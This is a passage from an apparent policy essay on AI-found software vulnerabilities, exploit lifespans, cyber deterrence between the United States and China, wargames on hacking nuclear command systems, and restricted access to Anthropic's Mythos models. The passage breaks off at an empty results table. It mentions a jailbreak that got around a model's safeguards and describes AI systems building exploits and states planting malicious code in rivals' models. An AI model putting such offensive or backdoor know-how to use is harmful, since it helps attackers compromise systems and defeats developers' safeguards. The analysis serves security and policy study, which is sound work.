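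Lifespans varied widely around the average. About a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted ten years or more (The Intercept, 2017). The RAND researchers found no pattern that would help an owner predict which exploits would last. The collection was also small and may have been unusual. Brown, of the exploit supplier Exodus, told Motherboard that in his experience the average lifespan was closer to one year and the maximum was three (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

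Herr and colleagues used a different method and found more rediscovery. They collected records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities from software makers and counted how often two people or teams had reported the same one. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system. For Chrome and Android, over 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. These figures correct the first version of the study, which had counted some duplicates that Google's own testing software had generated and some repeated reports from a single person.

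RAND followed secret flaws until somebody else found them, whereas Herr and colleagues looked at people who report bugs, many of whom search the same popular products for the same rewards. Neither study could compare the secret stocks of two governments. Herr and colleagues came closest by examining five serious vulnerabilities that leaked from the NSA, one of which somebody else had already found and used. They warn against reading much into this because nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its stock the five represented.

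How long an exploit lasted also depended on the target. In separate work, RAND found that makers issued minor software updates every 20 days on average for mobile phones, but only every 178 days for industrial control systems. Because exploits expire, states were replenishing their arsenals long before AI made it cheaper. RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost the United States between $125 million and $375 million over five years.

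### Do different AI models find the same flaws?

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether one AI system can find flaws that another has already found. The researchers work for AISLE, whose AI analyser has found more than 280 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. They chose 95 of these, in eight open-source projects, and retrieved versions of the code that still contained them. The projects include OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, and curl, which transfers data.

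Each AI model received the code and the names of the files to examine, but no description of the flaw. A separate model graded the reports without being shown which system had written them. A report counted only if it matched the flaw's location in the code, cause, method of attack and harm. The ten models tested were all small or cheap and came from American, Chinese and European developers. Each went through all 95 cases four times with a prepared security briefing on the code and four times without.

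The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws over four attempts. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62 with the briefing. Simecek and colleagues do not list how many flaws both models found, but all ten models together found 84 with the briefing, so the overlap must be at least 65 + 62 − 84 = 43. The Chinese model therefore found at least 66% of the flaws that luna found. If a rival's model matched this rate and the rival repaired everything it found, the persistence of the flaws luna found would be at most 0.34, close to the low value in the worked example.

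But the test made rediscovery easier than it would be for a state. The models were told which file to look at, which removed much of the search, while a government would have to scan millions of lines of code without that hint. The flaws were already public, so some models may have seen them in training. All ten models also used the same software framework and instructions, which may have led them to similar findings. The company that built the test sells AI security tools.

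The flaws that models missed matter as much for an arsenal as those they found. With the briefing, every model found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. Of the 21, 18 were in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP. Nine of the 11 were in C, the language of much basic internet software, and the typical model found only 31% of the C flaws. Two rivals with cheap models would thus quickly exhaust each other's stock of simple web flaws but probably miss many of the deeper ones.

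Whether a model finds a flaw also depends on chance. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw at all, it did so in only some of its four attempts. One attempt by each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average, slightly more than four attempts by the best model. A state that wants to know whether its rival could find a flaw would therefore learn more by testing several models than by running its own repeatedly. A rival with more computing power will also rediscover more flaws, even if its model is no better.

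These were cheap models, and a flaw that only the strongest system can find may stay secret for longer. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, estimates that models anyone can download reached the scores of closed ones about eight months later on twelve security benchmarks. One downloadable model, GLM 5.3, came close sooner. It was released four months after Mythos Preview went to selected organisations, and it built complete exploits for browser flaws in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. If a state found a flaw with the best model in April, many others might therefore have a tool able to find it by some time between August and December.

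### Duplicate reports

Open-source projects have seen rediscovery happen outside the laboratory. Developers usually keep a reported flaw secret, or under embargo, while they write a fix. In April 2026 Lang wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on an open-source security mailing list, that his team at Red Hat was seeing independent groups with AI tools report the same issue during the embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, replied that the same was happening with the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in May that people had reported perhaps a third of its valid security bugs more than once.

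The Linux kernel documentation now says that anyone who finds a bug with AI "must treat it as public", because several researchers keep reporting the same AI-found bugs to the security team, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, wrote in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) that if you found a bug with AI, somebody else probably did too.

ROI AI, a company that reports AI-found bugs, disagreed, saying it had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one large project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. That is too few to outweigh the experience of the Linux and Samba developers, but it suggests that duplication varies between projects.

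These accounts are good evidence that people who run similar tools on the same well-known code find the same flaws. Tom's Hardware points out that the Linux researchers were often using the same AI tools, and that on a private list they could not see what others had already sent. Two rival states would differ more. They might use separately trained models to search software that few volunteers examine, so they would probably find the same flaws less often than bug reporters do. Developers would have no way to observe this overlap, because the states would not report the flaws they wanted to keep.

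A flaw in the programming language PHP in October 2026 shows the danger of collisions. Lbath and colleagues report that three parties submitted the flaw within six weeks, and that attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. If a state were keeping such a flaw secret, the first report to the developers would start the process of disclosure without the state knowing.

### How long a known flaw stays open

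When both rivals find the same flaw, each can still exploit it until somebody writes a fix and operators install it. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 newly published vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Few of the records name the tool that found the flaw, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to AI. Software makers did not fix flaws any faster over the same period. In a sample of 1,417 coordinated disclosures since 2016, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year, including 2026.

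Flaws are fixed faster when the code's owner is prepared to handle reports. Google fixed outside reports about Chrome in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, and reports that credited an AI system in 16 to 26 days. Volunteers who receive large batches of reports do much worse. In the programmes that Lbath and colleagues examined, maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26% of the flaws that outsiders reported in bulk, including those found through Project Glasswing. Programmes that sent selected reports reached 58 to 94%. However, bulk reports also had a poor record before AI, and the programmes' findings differ in severity and validity.

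*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models the discovery and repair of software flaws as a queue. Flaws arrive at a rate that depends on how quickly AI finds them and how many are left to find, and staff repair them at a limited rate. If the average arrival rate stays above repair capacity, the backlog keeps growing. Faghani then simulated 260 connected systems in which the backlog makes each system easier to break into and intruders can spread between them. Faster discovery led to more compromised systems, and doubling repair capacity reduced the damage. These results follow partly from assumptions about how a backlog increases risk, which Faghani did not measure in a real organisation.

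Installing the fix takes more time. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that a patch for ordinary office software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines, and Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025. Bagnall concludes that it matters more for everyone to patch at the same time now that AI makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch. When someone else rediscovers a flaw that a state has kept secret, that state and everyone else may therefore still have months to use it against targets that are slow to patch.

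### How many AI-found flaws attackers use

Attackers do not seem to be exploiting AI-found flaws unusually often, as they might if AI had already set off a rush to use exploits before they expire. In data from the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. This was about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The 1.3% rate is below the historical 5 to 6%, perhaps because attackers had had only a few months to use flaws published in 2026.

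The evidence on speed is mixed. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. That share should rise if states and criminals are using up their zero-days early. Lbath and colleagues found no clear change in the US government's list of exploited flaws. Among flaws added to the list within 90 days of publication, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year since 2022.

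It is too early to take much comfort from these numbers. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that the main AI bug-finding programmes began only in April and May, so they ran for less than half of the period. The data also cover only published flaws and detected attacks, so they would miss a secret exploit that a state used undetected and never lost. VulnCheck's figures are reasonable evidence against a wave of mass attacks in early 2026, but they provide almost no evidence of what governments did with their own stocks of exploits.

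### When arsenals empty and when attacks come sooner

Governments lose exploits when the people who find software flaws report them and the fixes reach important machines before an attacker does. This is most likely for software that both countries use and that its makers can update automatically. For example, if American and Chinese researchers both report the same flaw in Chrome, Google may fix it in a few weeks, and both governments lose the exploit even if they wanted to keep it. If only intelligence agencies find the flaw, it may stay unpatched, since each agency has a reason not to report it.

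The number of flaws also matters. If serious flaws are scarce, two rivals with good models will find mostly the same ones, and repairs will eventually leave little to exploit. If they are plentiful, each side can lose hundreds and still have others that the rival has not found. Faghani's model also includes the possibility that programmers add new flaws as fast as AI finds old ones, so the supply never runs out. The evidence so far suggests that serious flaws are plentiful. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the code, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025, with no sign that the supply was running out. Frequent duplicate discoveries are consistent with a large supply if models find the same easy flaws first and then find different hard ones.

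A state attacks sooner when it expects to lose an exploit, has few others, and sees little downside to using it. The first effect would probably be more break-ins, well before any sabotage. Patching a flaw stops new intruders from using it but does not remove one who has already installed another way back in. A state that expects its exploit to stop working next month can use it now to install hidden access without damaging anything, and decide later what to do with that access. If the target finds it, the security dilemma described earlier begins.

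A known repair date increases the pressure to use an exploit. Suppose two rivals agreed to exchange lists of secret flaws on June 1, and each expected the other to patch immediately. On May 31 every exploit on the lists would have zero persistence and zero stealth, meaning it would stop working the next day whether or not it was used. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the owner should then use it for any gain at all. An exchange without notice would avoid that rush, though each side would still have to trust the other to list its best flaws. Operators who patch slowly would also be at risk after the exchange. If phones were updated within weeks but power plants only after six months, anyone who had read the list could attack the power plants in the meantime.

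## Whether equal capability deters attack

If the United States and China could each shut down the other's power grid with a cyberattack, each might hold back for fear of retaliation. This is the main argument for parity, and Zhou Hongyi used it to argue that China needed its own deterrent to Mythos. It is modeled on mutually assured destruction in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither could gain by striking first.

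In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) compare a stable rivalry to a thermostat, because when one side disturbs the balance, the system restores it. They see no such self-correction in cyber conflict today and don't expect it soon.

### What retaliation has to do

Suppose state A would gain G by attacking state B. After the attack, B can still retaliate with probability s, and it correctly identifies A as the attacker with probability a. Retaliation costs A an amount H. If B always retaliates when it can, A loses by attacking whenever

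s × a × H > G

Suppose A would gain 20 from attacking (G) and lose 100 if B retaliated (H). If the chance that B's weapons survive the attack (s) and the chance that B identifies the attacker (a) are both 0.95, A expects to lose about 90 to retaliation and has good reason not to attack. If both chances fall to 0.4, A expects to lose only 16, so it would benefit from attacking even though B's weapons are as powerful as before. These numbers affect A's decision only if A has a rough idea of them. Nuclear deterrence therefore relies on forces that survive a first strike, strength that the rival can see, damage that it can predict, and attackers that the victim can identify.

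The inequality does not require equal strength. A weaker state can deter a stronger one if enough of its forces would survive an attack, and two equally strong states may each want to strike first if doing so would disarm the other.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds reassurance as a condition for deterrence, drawing on Thomas Schelling's theory of coercion. A state has to believe that its rival will leave it alone if it holds back. AI could weaken that belief, because the state may doubt that its rival can stop weapons that act very quickly and on their own.

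### Which conditions hold for AI hacking tools

Offensive AI tools should survive an attack quite well, since a state can keep copies of the model weights in many places. The computers that run them are easier to find, and Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that AI computing power is concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage. Such sabotage would mostly hinder the training of new models. Retaliation needs much less computing power than training, judging by the low cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against AISI's hardened network.

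B's access to A's networks is less likely to survive, because A can put its security staff on alert, disconnect important systems and install every available patch before attacking. B may then lose hidden access that took years to arrange, and the exploits it was saving may stop working. B could still find new exploits, but its retaliation might be delayed by weeks. Delayed retaliation can still deter A if A believes it will come.

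A state can parade a missile without making it less useful, but a rival that sees an exploit can patch the flaw. Lonergan expects this need for secrecy to make it hard for states to signal military AI capabilities by displaying them. AI helps in one respect, because a government can now publish test results showing that its system is good at breaking into networks without revealing a particular flaw. The results would not show the rival whether anyone is already inside its power grid.

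Damage is also much less predictable than with a nuclear warhead. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that many analysts consider the effects of past cyberattacks small and reversible, and that hacking played a fairly limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to Healey and Snyder, cyber capabilities have never been destructive enough for mutually assured destruction, though AI makes such destruction slightly more plausible. If two states with the same AI system are unequally vulnerable, the less vulnerable one has less to fear, so the system would not deter both equally.

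The last condition, a known attacker, is weaker as well, because tracing a cyberattack takes longer than tracing a missile and can go wrong.

This fits the record Lonergan describes, in which great powers have struggled to deter hacking in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks in particular contexts. Spying brings steady gains and is rarely punished severely. If a cyberattack caused a blackout that killed thousands, the victim might respond with missiles, so H would include everything in its arsenal. Conventional and nuclear forces are therefore probably the main deterrent to the worst cyberattacks, and matching the rival's hacking tools may add little.

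### Whether AI favours attack or defence

A state can also deter an attack by making it likely to fail, which lowers the attacker's expected gain (G). Whether AI makes this easier depends on how it affects the offence-defence balance.

Lohn considered how AI might change nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, nine that defenders do, and 48 propositions from other scholars about the nature of such conflict. Attackers choose when and whom to strike and may need only one success, while defenders design the network, can watch what happens inside it, and outnumber the attackers. Lohn identified 44 likely effects of AI and concluded that they give no single answer about which side AI favors, because it will strengthen some of these factors, weaken others and leave some unchanged. Lohn calls the individual assessments preliminary.

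The answer also depends on whether "advantage" refers to how likely states are to attack, what attack and defence cost, how much damage attacks do, or how well threats work. One of these can rise while another falls. For example, a small country might use AI to gain influence by threatening many targets in a large one, while actual attacks became rarer.

*The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) argues that automation helps defenders more overall, especially in conflicts between states. Attackers have to deceive and defenders have to detect, and language models are better at detecting. An attack also becomes harder to automate as it moves from finding a flaw to building an exploit, manipulating the system and producing an effect. Important targets tend to have large networks, which give a defender's AI more data. Maschmeyer therefore expects the defenders' advantage to grow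 with the stakes.

Maschmeyer tested this on three cases. The AI system Xbow topped a ranking of bug hunters in June 2025 with close to 1,000 reports, but most described simpler flaws. The Chinese operation that used Anthropic's coding tool mostly failed, although AI did 80 to 90% of the work. In an attack on the Mexican government, a small group needed more than 1,000 prompts to steal 150 gigabytes of data, whereas human hackers had stolen more than 15 times as much from it a month earlier. In each case, AI made hacking more efficient without clearly achieving anything that skilled people couldn't.

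The article appeared on April 8, 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Later results count against the theory's claim that building exploits would be one of the harder steps to automate, since Mythos Preview did it without help. The claim about deception has held up better, since evasion was GPT-6 Astra's weak point in Irregular's tests. Maschmeyer also made the forecast conditional on prompt patching, but Lbath and colleagues found no speed-up in patching in 2026.

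Stronger defence would not necessarily make a crisis safer, because cyberattacks between states could become rarer but more dangerous. Maschmeyer expects that if ordinary operations keep failing, some states may gamble on one dramatic strike, with a higher risk of unintended escalation.

### Hacking under the protection of nuclear weapons

Glenn Snyder's stability-instability paradox suggests another way deterrence could increase conflict. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each can fight at a lower level with less fear of the consequences. India and Pakistan, for instance, fought a conventional battle at Kargil when both had nuclear weapons. Similarly, if parity deters catastrophic cyberattacks, such as those that cause blackouts, two states may feel freer to spy on each other and sabotage each other's systems.

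Supporters of persistent engagement think that this constant low-level conflict can produce stability. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that states are always in contact in cyberspace, so the United States has to keep disrupting its rivals' operations rather than wait to be attacked. They argue that each side learns what the other will tolerate through repeated action and reaction, and that the two sides arrive at limits without signing an agreement. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking organisation, adopted much of this approach in 2018.

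Healey and Snyder doubt that this learning works. They compare the theory with tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, which won Robert Axelrod's 1980 tournament of repeated games. Tit-for-tat works well when both players can see what the other did. In cyber conflict, one state may mistake the other's ordinary spying for preparation for sabotage and retaliate, starting a cycle of retaliation. The rivals also disagree about the rules. For example, American intelligence agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 US election partly because he saw the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal as American attacks on Russia.

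Healey and Snyder find no obvious drop in hostile activity after eight years of persistent engagement. This is only moderate evidence against the policy, because nobody knows how much worse the attacks would have been without it. Their best counterexample is the political pressure the United States put on China in 2013 over commercial spying. China later sharply reduced this spying, according to US officials and the security company FireEye.

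Parity would be more likely to calm this conflict if neither side wanted more than parity. Healey and Snyder distinguish a balanced competition, in which each state takes what benefits it can without seeking supremacy, from a limited competition for dominance. Ordinary prudence may be enough to prevent escalation in a balanced competition. In a competition for dominance, each side expects to win eventually, so agreed rules are more necessary but less likely. American officials now speak openly of dominating cyberspace, and fast progress in AI makes that goal look more achievable.

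### Threats to nuclear command systems

Nuclear command, control and communications systems carry warnings to a country's leaders and launch orders to its forces. Unlike an attack on a bank or power grid, an attack on these systems threatens the ability to retaliate, which deters nuclear war. If one state could block its rival's launch orders, the rival could not fire the missiles that survived a first strike.

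A secret exploit of this kind can also make a crisis harder to settle. A can't reveal the exploit without losing it, so B still believes its nuclear threats work and refuses to back down. A also refuses because it knows about the exploit. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* describes A's reason for secrecy as a rational incentive to misrepresent the balance of power in a nuclear crisis.

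Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command networks can encourage deliberate escalation, since an attacker may be able to disable a great deal by hitting one point. Complex networks, or those that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, create more risk of accidental or unintended nuclear use. An intruder trying to disrupt a conventional operation could appear to be preparing a nuclear attack.

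An exploit that disabled a whole nuclear arsenal would be very hard to build. Delaney thinks that even an AI system far better than any human would struggle, because a state can keep its command systems off outside networks, and a partly successful attack might leave dozens of warheads usable. However, command systems are becoming more digital. In 2017 the United States began a modernisation programme that devotes more than $77 billion to replacing older analogue equipment. A government under threat would also have to act on its beliefs about what an exploit could do, and those beliefs might be quite wrong.

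### A wargame with exploits against nuclear command

Older theory predicted that a state that feared for its command systems might launch nuclear weapons early, while it still could. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested this prediction in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, using a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams. They ran it at military colleges, universities and a US nuclear weapons laboratory, in several other countries, and online. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose neighbour was equally strong. In the first scenario, the neighbour took control of a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

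The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. The first had an exploit that would very probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long. The second learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. The third had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither.

| Who has an exploit | Went on nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Used the exploit, scenario 1 | Used the exploit, scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
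|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the team | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Both sides | 38% | About half as many | 92% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour | 28% | None to use | None to use | 0% |
| Neither side | 28% | None to use | None to use | 0% |

Parity seems to have deterred some teams in the milder crisis, when teams that were vulnerable themselves used their exploit about half as often as teams that were not. In the severe crisis this effect disappeared. Parity instead undermined crisis stability, because some teams attacked out of fear that the neighbour had already compromised their system. They hoped to prevent or delay a nuclear launch.

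Fear alone did not make teams strike first. No team without an exploit used nuclear weapons, and many players whose side was vulnerable said the vulnerability made them more cautious, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Teams used nuclear weapons in 9% of the games in the second scenario, which is about ten teams at most. If the exploit had made no difference, and the four groups were about the same size, the chance of all these teams having one would be under 1%. The gap between 21% and 11% is much weaker evidence, because it is a difference of about three teams. The game therefore suggests that rivals are safer when neither has such an exploit, but it provides little evidence on whether they are safer when both have one than when only one does.

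Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. They described the exploit and the vulnerability to players in almost the same uncertain terms, yet players trusted the exploit and sometimes played down the vulnerability. In the second scenario, just over 30% of teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for that scenario discussed attacking the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 planned to use an exploit, and 19 of those combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Players often saw hacking as quieter and less escalatory, but it encouraged some of them to plan a much larger attack.

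To protect their ability to retaliate, some vulnerable teams gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate the launch. One team ordered its commanders to respond with nuclear weapons to a successful attack on the command system, even if no nuclear attack had taken place. Such measures also make it easier for a technical fault or false alarm to start a nuclear war.

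### What wargames cannot show

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit in this game much more powerful than a real one was likely to be, so that if players ignored it, they would probably ignore weaker exploits too. Since players did use it, the percentages may overstate what would happen with a realistic exploit. The teams also planned without a live opponent, so the game shows what they would do first but not whether the two sides would escalate or de-escalate after several moves.

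The game also did not include an AI system. Each team had one exploit that might soon stop working, which may have encouraged them to use it. They might have behaved differently if they'd had an AI system that could replace the exploit.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* lists more general problems with wargames: they usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and players are biased towards action. Schneider and colleagues largely avoided the first two by using 115 teams and random assignment. The bias towards action is harder to remove, because players come to a crisis game expecting to do something, whereas a real cabinet may strongly want a reason to do nothing.

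In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran randomised crisis games with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. Its report, *Algorithmic Stability*, found that varying the rival's level of military AI had no observable effect on strategy. This is some evidence against the assumption that AI parity alone changes how leaders behave. But the games concerned military AI in general, and no AI system at the time could hack as well as Mythos Preview.

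Newer games, such as RAND's Breakwater (2026), deal directly with the US-Chinese AI rivalry. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, Americans played the US government in a 2027 crisis over Taiwan. China was played by an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten areas of attack, including ports, railways and airports. An agent built from past operations may imitate China's habits well, but it is a poor guide to how China would use a capability it has never had.

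### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. A state that alone had such a system might dominate all others, so they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close. Sabotage could begin with hacking that spoils a training run and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. Equal offensive AI cyber capabilities would thus give each side a way to hold back the other's AI.

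Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader, and estimates how likely each one is if those before it are true:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down and does not risk a world war (60%).

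Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.25, so Delaney puts the chance that MAIM slows AI development in this way at about 25%. This is one analyst's judgement, and it is sensitive to small changes in the three estimates. The result would be 51% if each claim were 80% likely, and 12.5% if each were 50% likely.

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that the threat is credible. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney answers that computing power is concentrated enough for smaller attacks to matter. China might also put malicious code into an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes, even if its data centres were undamaged.

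Mazarr also objects that AI progress has no obvious point at which a rival should attack. Delaney replies that a threat can deter without a clear line. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility still makes it more careful. Minor sabotage could also serve as a warning before anything worse. The comparison with aircraft is only partly convincing, since progress inside an AI laboratory is much harder to observe than a plane crossing a border. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might start a war over a mistake.

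The deepest disagreement is over whether Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is comparable to nuclear deterrence. Mutually assured destruction worked because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be able to strike first successfully and to stay ready to do so. MAIM might therefore improve arms-race stability, by making it pointless to rush ahead, but worsen crisis stability.

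Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would give states a reason to leave their AI projects partly exposed to hacking. Delaney notes that its supporters might not want data centres to have the strongest possible cybersecurity, since a rival that can monitor and sabotage a project by hacking has less need to bomb it. But weaker security would also make the model weights easier to steal, and theft would benefit the rival much more than sabotage would and do more harm to the owner.

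Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while making their infrastructure hard to disable and keeping up with each other's progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) similarly proposes deterring attacks by making the AI industry more resilient. This approach is closer to Cold War deterrence, because a state that can survive an attack has less reason to strike early. Mazarr's proposal depends on AI advancing gradually and unevenly, so that no single step gives one side overwhelming power. If a small lead could suddenly widen, the trailing state might attack first.

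### Promising restraint

A leading state could instead try to convince its rivals that it would not use its lead to threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this if it acquired AI powerful enough to overwhelm other countries. The paper covers much more than hacking, but a state with a large lead in offensive AI would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its rivals could not rely on its word alone that it has no plans to attack, because the claim is easy to make and an aggressive state would make it too.

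One solution is a costly signal, an action or commitment that would hurt an aggressive state too much to be worth faking. A public promise can serve as one if breaking it would damage the country's reputation. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by exploiting its lead and lose 20 by breaking its word. It would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then break it. The promise distinguishes a peaceful government from an aggressive one only if the aggressive one would lose more than 100 by breaking it. A loss that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far more powerful, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem.

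Governments also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A signal of current intentions does little to reassure a rival that believes the current president but fears the next one, or that fears having so much power would change the current one's mind.

Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more feasible when the rival is uncertain. Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that AI could give any country overwhelming power, a 50% chance that, if so, the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that it would then use that power against China. The overall danger is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%. If American commitments lowered the last probability to 20%, the danger would fall to 5%. That could make a preventive war not worth the risk, even though Beijing still did not trust Washington. The commitments would also have to last only until China caught up.

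The United States could start with diplomacy, rules for how agencies use AI internally, and changes to who can authorise the use of AI in war. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. Rivals would struggle to verify some of these measures, and a later government could reverse many of them. Patell and Guest therefore also consider foreclosure guarantees, which are actions that would make it very difficult or impossible for the leading state to overwhelm its rivals, even if it later wanted to.

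Wargame players were so eager to use exploits against nuclear command systems that a promise not to attack those systems would be valuable but hard to believe. Schneider and colleagues point out that states have no real way to verify whether a rival is following a norm against such attacks. A state that knew of a flaw in its rival's command system could tell the rival about it so that the rival could repair it, but this would guarantee only that the state couldn't use that particular exploit.

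## Giving a rival access for defence

A state could let a rival use the state's best AI model to check all of a bank's or power company's software, while keeping the model on the state's own computers. This could help the rival much more than telling it about one software flaw, which helps it repair only that flaw. No government is publicly known to have given a rival this kind of supervised access to an offensive AI cyber capability. In 2026, though, Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with some organisations and refused it to others, largely along geopolitical lines, and the results give some idea of what the excluded side lost.

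### Who could use Mythos in 2026

Project Glasswing began on April 7 with twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic. They could use Mythos Preview to search their own software and open-source software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Chinese and Russian organisations could not take part. Anthropic already excluded both countries from its supported regions, and in September 2025 it had extended the ban to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate.

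In April a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic staff at a closed meeting in Singapore, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and asked the company to change its policy and give China access to Mythos. Anthropic refused. The New York Times broke the story in May, according to *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026) in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報). The meeting was a Track 2 dialogue, an unofficial conversation that often precedes formal talks. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model* reports that the White House National Security Council reacted with alarm, and that American officials told The New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. Beijing's approval is the officials' inference, and China may have wanted the model for defence, attack or both. Whatever the purpose, the request was for the model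 itself, which a user could use on anyone's code.

On June 12 the Trump administration went further than Anthropic had, ordering the company to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States" (The Business Times, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*, 2026). The order covered even some of Anthropic's own employees (Sherwood News, *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI*) and led to the worldwide shutdown described earlier. Anthropic believed the government acted because of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable 5, the publicly available version. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) credits Amazon with discovering the jailbreak and adds that officials suspected the China-linked group mentioned earlier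 of using it, but Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

The government soon loosened the order, letting Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" on June 26, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). By October the company was offering its newest models to security teams in three tiers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the tier with the fewest restrictions is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and that Anthropic vets these organisations together with the US government.

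The June order also cut off businesses and governments in allied countries from the models without warning, leaving them no contractual remedy (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in July that export controls and geopolitics would keep shaping access, so the country would use several providers. A rival would have even less reason to rely on an American model for its routine defence. A single test of its software would be safer for the rival than a service Washington could switch off, because it would keep the repairs.

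### What firms without access lost

Mosk used the uneven access to Mythos as a natural experiment. He counted the flaws listed each month in public vulnerability records for each firm's products, then compared how the counts changed at firms with and without access. If disclosures tripled at firms with access and rose by half at the others, for example, the relative increase would be 100%, since 3 / 1.5 = 2.

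The firms with access were the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. A second comparison group was 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and several banks, that were not members at launch. Some may have joined in June, so Mosk ended that comparison in May.

| Compared with Glasswing firms | Period | Relative rise in disclosed flaws |
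|---|---|---|
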